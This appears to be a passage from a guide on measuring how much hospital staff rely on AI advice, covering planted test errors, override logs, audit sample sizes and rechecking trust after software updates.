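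A radiologist could practice without AI by reading one batch of scans a week alone, then comparing the answers with the AI's before sending out the results. Each patient would still benefit from both readings, and the hospital could measure how well the radiologist performs unaided.

Planted tests give people practice with dangers they rarely meet. Airport baggage screeners seldom see a real weapon, so their software sometimes adds a picture of one to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. Soon after responding, screeners learn that it was a test and whether they passed, and managers can estimate how many weapons screeners miss. Rarity itself makes targets easier to miss. In an experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), volunteers searching cluttered pictures missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

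Planting a picture of a gun tests whether a screener can spot it. To test reliance on AI, the organisation also has to plant wrong advice. For example, a hospital could show a radiologist an old scan with a known cancer that its software had missed, or a healthy scan on which the software had marked a tumour. Some test cases must come with correct advice, because otherwise someone who rejected all advice would get a perfect score.

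Staff should know that tests take place, and the software must keep them out of real patients' records. As with reports of near misses, people will be less open about their mistakes if managers use test results to punish them. Too many tests would also teach staff to expect more errors than really occur. They might then reject more good advice, just as frequent false alarms make people slow to respond.

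### How to measure reliance at work

No single measure shows whether staff trust an aid the right amount.

| Measure | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | How reliable staff think the aid is | They may act differently from what they say |
| Override log | How often staff reject advice | It doesn't show whether the advice was right |
| Audit of real cases | How often staff follow wrong advice and reject right advice | Few audited cases contain wrong advice |
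| Planted errors | How often staff follow particular kinds of wrong advice | The errors may be unlike natural ones |
| Work without the aid | What staff can do alone | They may try harder when the aid is off |

A useful questionnaire asks staff for numbers that managers can check, so "How many cancers does the software miss in every 100?" is a better question than "Do you trust the software?" Staff should answer separately for each function, since people who correctly judge how reliable an aid's alarms are may be wrong about its diagnoses.

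Override logs have to be compared with later evidence of who was right. If staff rejected 8% of recommendations last year and 2% this year, the software may have improved, or staff may have stopped checking it. Recording the user's first answer makes the log more informative, but it also has the drawbacks of making people answer before they see the recommendation.

### An example of monitoring in a hospital

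Suppose a hospital's software advises radiologists on 20,000 scans a year and is wrong on 2% of them. The hospital wants to know how much of that wrong advice its radiologists follow. The number of wrong recommendations it needs to examine is approximately:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the expected over-reliance rate, d is the margin of error and 1.96 is the value for 95% confidence. The hospital doesn't know p in advance, so it uses 50%, which gives the largest sample. Because only one scan in 50 comes with wrong advice, it has to audit 50 times as many scans.

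| Margin of error | Wrong recommendations needed | Scans to audit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percentage points | 24 | 1,200 |
| 10 percentage points | 96 | 4,800 |
| 5 percentage points | 384 | 19,200 |

At ten minutes a scan, an audit of 4,800 scans would take 800 hours. It would measure under-reliance much more precisely, because about 4,700 of the scans would come with correct advice. If radiologists rejected 3% of that advice, the margin of error would be only about half a percentage point.

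Planting errors is an easier way to measure over-reliance. The hospital could take 96 old scans that the software is known to have misread and mix them with new ones over a year. Reading them at five minutes each would take eight hours, although someone would first have to find the scans and confirm the right answers.

Suppose radiologists follow the wrong advice on 38 of the 96 scans, or 40% (95% confidence interval roughly 30% to 50%). The hospital then gives the same scans to other radiologists without the software, and they make the same mistake on 24. The software therefore seems to have caused the mistake on about 15% of the scans, and radiologists would probably have made the other 24 mistakes anyway.

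At that rate, the 400 wrong recommendations the software makes each year would cause about 58 additional mistakes. But with only 96 test cases, the true number could be from about 6 to 111. The hospital should compare this with the number of mistakes the software prevents. If correct recommendations prevent 300 a year, switching the software off would cause more mistakes than it avoided, but training with the kinds of error it makes would be worthwhile.

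The sample is too small to judge individuals. If 12 radiologists each read eight of the test scans and one follows the wrong advice on four, the 95% confidence interval for that person's rate of following wrong advice runs from about 16% to 84%. The formula also understates the uncertainty in the hospital's overall estimate, because answers from the same radiologist tend to be alike.

### Starting again after a software update

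After an update, people's past experience with an aid can mislead them about how it will behave, even when the new version is more accurate. In 2019 Bansal and colleagues showed that a better AI can make a team perform worse if it starts to fail in cases where its users have learned to trust it.

Suppose the old version of some software that reads scans makes 50 errors in 1,000 scans, all on patients with metal implants. Radiologists have learned to check those scans and catch 40 of the errors, so 10 remain. The new version makes only 30 errors, but on scans of very thin patients, which nobody has learned to check. If radiologists catch only three, 27 remain. The new version makes 40% fewer errors, but radiologists miss nearly three times as many.

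To find such changes before staff do, a hospital can run both versions on the same past cases and list those that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. It can then tell staff on which kinds of case the software has become less reliable, and use some of these cases in training and planted tests. It also has to recheck any confidence display. In Qazi and colleagues' trial, the threshold for a red light depended on ChatGPT's usual accuracy, so a new model would need a new threshold. The hospital can do all this only if the supplier tells it when the software changes, which is a good reason to require notice in the contract.

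Even a perfect record is weaker evidence of reliability after an update. If hospital staff have verified 1,000 recommendations and found no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.3%. If the hospital can't show that the new version behaves like the old one, staff have to start counting again, and after 100 error-free recommendations the error rate could still be as high as 3%.
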